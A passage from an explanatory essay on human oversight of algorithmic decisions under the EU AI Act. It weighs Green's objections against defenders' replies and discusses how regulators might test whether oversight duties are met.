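Green's second objection is that oversight rules can make matters worse. They reassure the public about a faulty algorithm, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the algorithm can blame the person who approved its output. One workshop participant accepted a similar responsibility, arguing that a person must answer for each grade because the AI cannot. Some participants were willing to finish the checking in their free time.

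Green proposes that an agency first justify in writing why it needs an algorithm for the decision, with evidence that the planned oversight works and that people decide better with the algorithm's help. The public would then review the case, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. Green does not want governments to let algorithms decide alone.

### How defenders of oversight can reply

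One reply is that lawmakers never meant oversight to be the only protection. Article 14 directs it particularly at risks that remain after the Act's other requirements have been applied. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also says in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that oversight is "not meant to be a catchall" for managing risk. This answers the charge that lawmakers expect too much from reviewers, but doesn't address whether reviewers make decisions worse.

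A second reply is that oversight fails when the conditions for it are missing. According to Faas and colleagues, Sterz and colleagues argue that a person can oversee a system effectively only if she has the power to change the result, knows enough to recognise a problem, is in control of herself (not exhausted, for example), and intends to do the job properly. On this view, a complaints reviewer who can override the system but never sees the call log doesn't know enough to recognise a problem. If her manager rewards her only for closing cases, she may no longer intend to do the job properly.

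Article 26 turns some of these conditions into duties by requiring competence, training and authority. It doesn't mention time, though "necessary support" could be read to include it. It also leaves organisations free to decide how to use their resources. A bank could therefore give a well-trained reviewer full authority but only three minutes per case, and still argue that it had complied.

The four conditions come from an argument about what effective oversight requires, not from evidence that meeting them improves decisions. They could also be used to explain away any failure. Although the bail judges had authority and a written report, most did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. A defender of the conditions could reply that these judges must have lacked the knowledge to recognise the algorithm's mistakes, but that explanation is useful only if somebody can check for the knowledge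 beforehand.

The evidence since Green's article is more mixed than his conclusion suggests. His main examples were risk scores and facial recognition, where the person sees little more than a number or a match. Law students using the Default Assistant, which pointed them to the relevant pages of a court file, decided more accurately than students without it. Green acknowledged that the hotline staff had caught many wrong scores. But no law required the assistant's citations or the staff's access to the county's records, so these results don't show that legally requiring oversight would produce the same benefit.

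Bad overrides don't settle whether an agency should use an algorithm, either. The bail study compared judges' decisions with the algorithm's, but Green's proposal also requires comparing judges who have the algorithm with judges who don't. If unaided judges make even worse decisions, withdrawing the algorithm would harm the people it was meant to protect.

### Checking whether the duty is met

Green and his critics could agree on testing oversight before relying on it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers how regulators might do this under Article 14, using methods that range from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure how well the oversight works.

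A checklist is enough to verify some of the duties. For example, an inspector can press the stop button and see whether the refunds halt. A checklist is much less informative about a reviewer's competence or authority. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies often point to an organisational chart as proof that they have assigned oversight properly. A chart can show a reviewer's rank, but not whether she has ever felt able to overrule the system.

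A claim that reviewers understand a system's limitations is also fairly easy to test. The bank could give each reviewer 20 settled complaints, five of which the system got wrong, and ask her to pick the five she would trust it with least, before she sees its recommendations. Someone who picked at random would find 1.25 of the errors on average. If reviewers do no better than that after six months on the job, they have not learned the system's error boundary, whatever their training records show. Article 14 sets no pass mark for such a test, so a regulator or a standards body would have to choose one.
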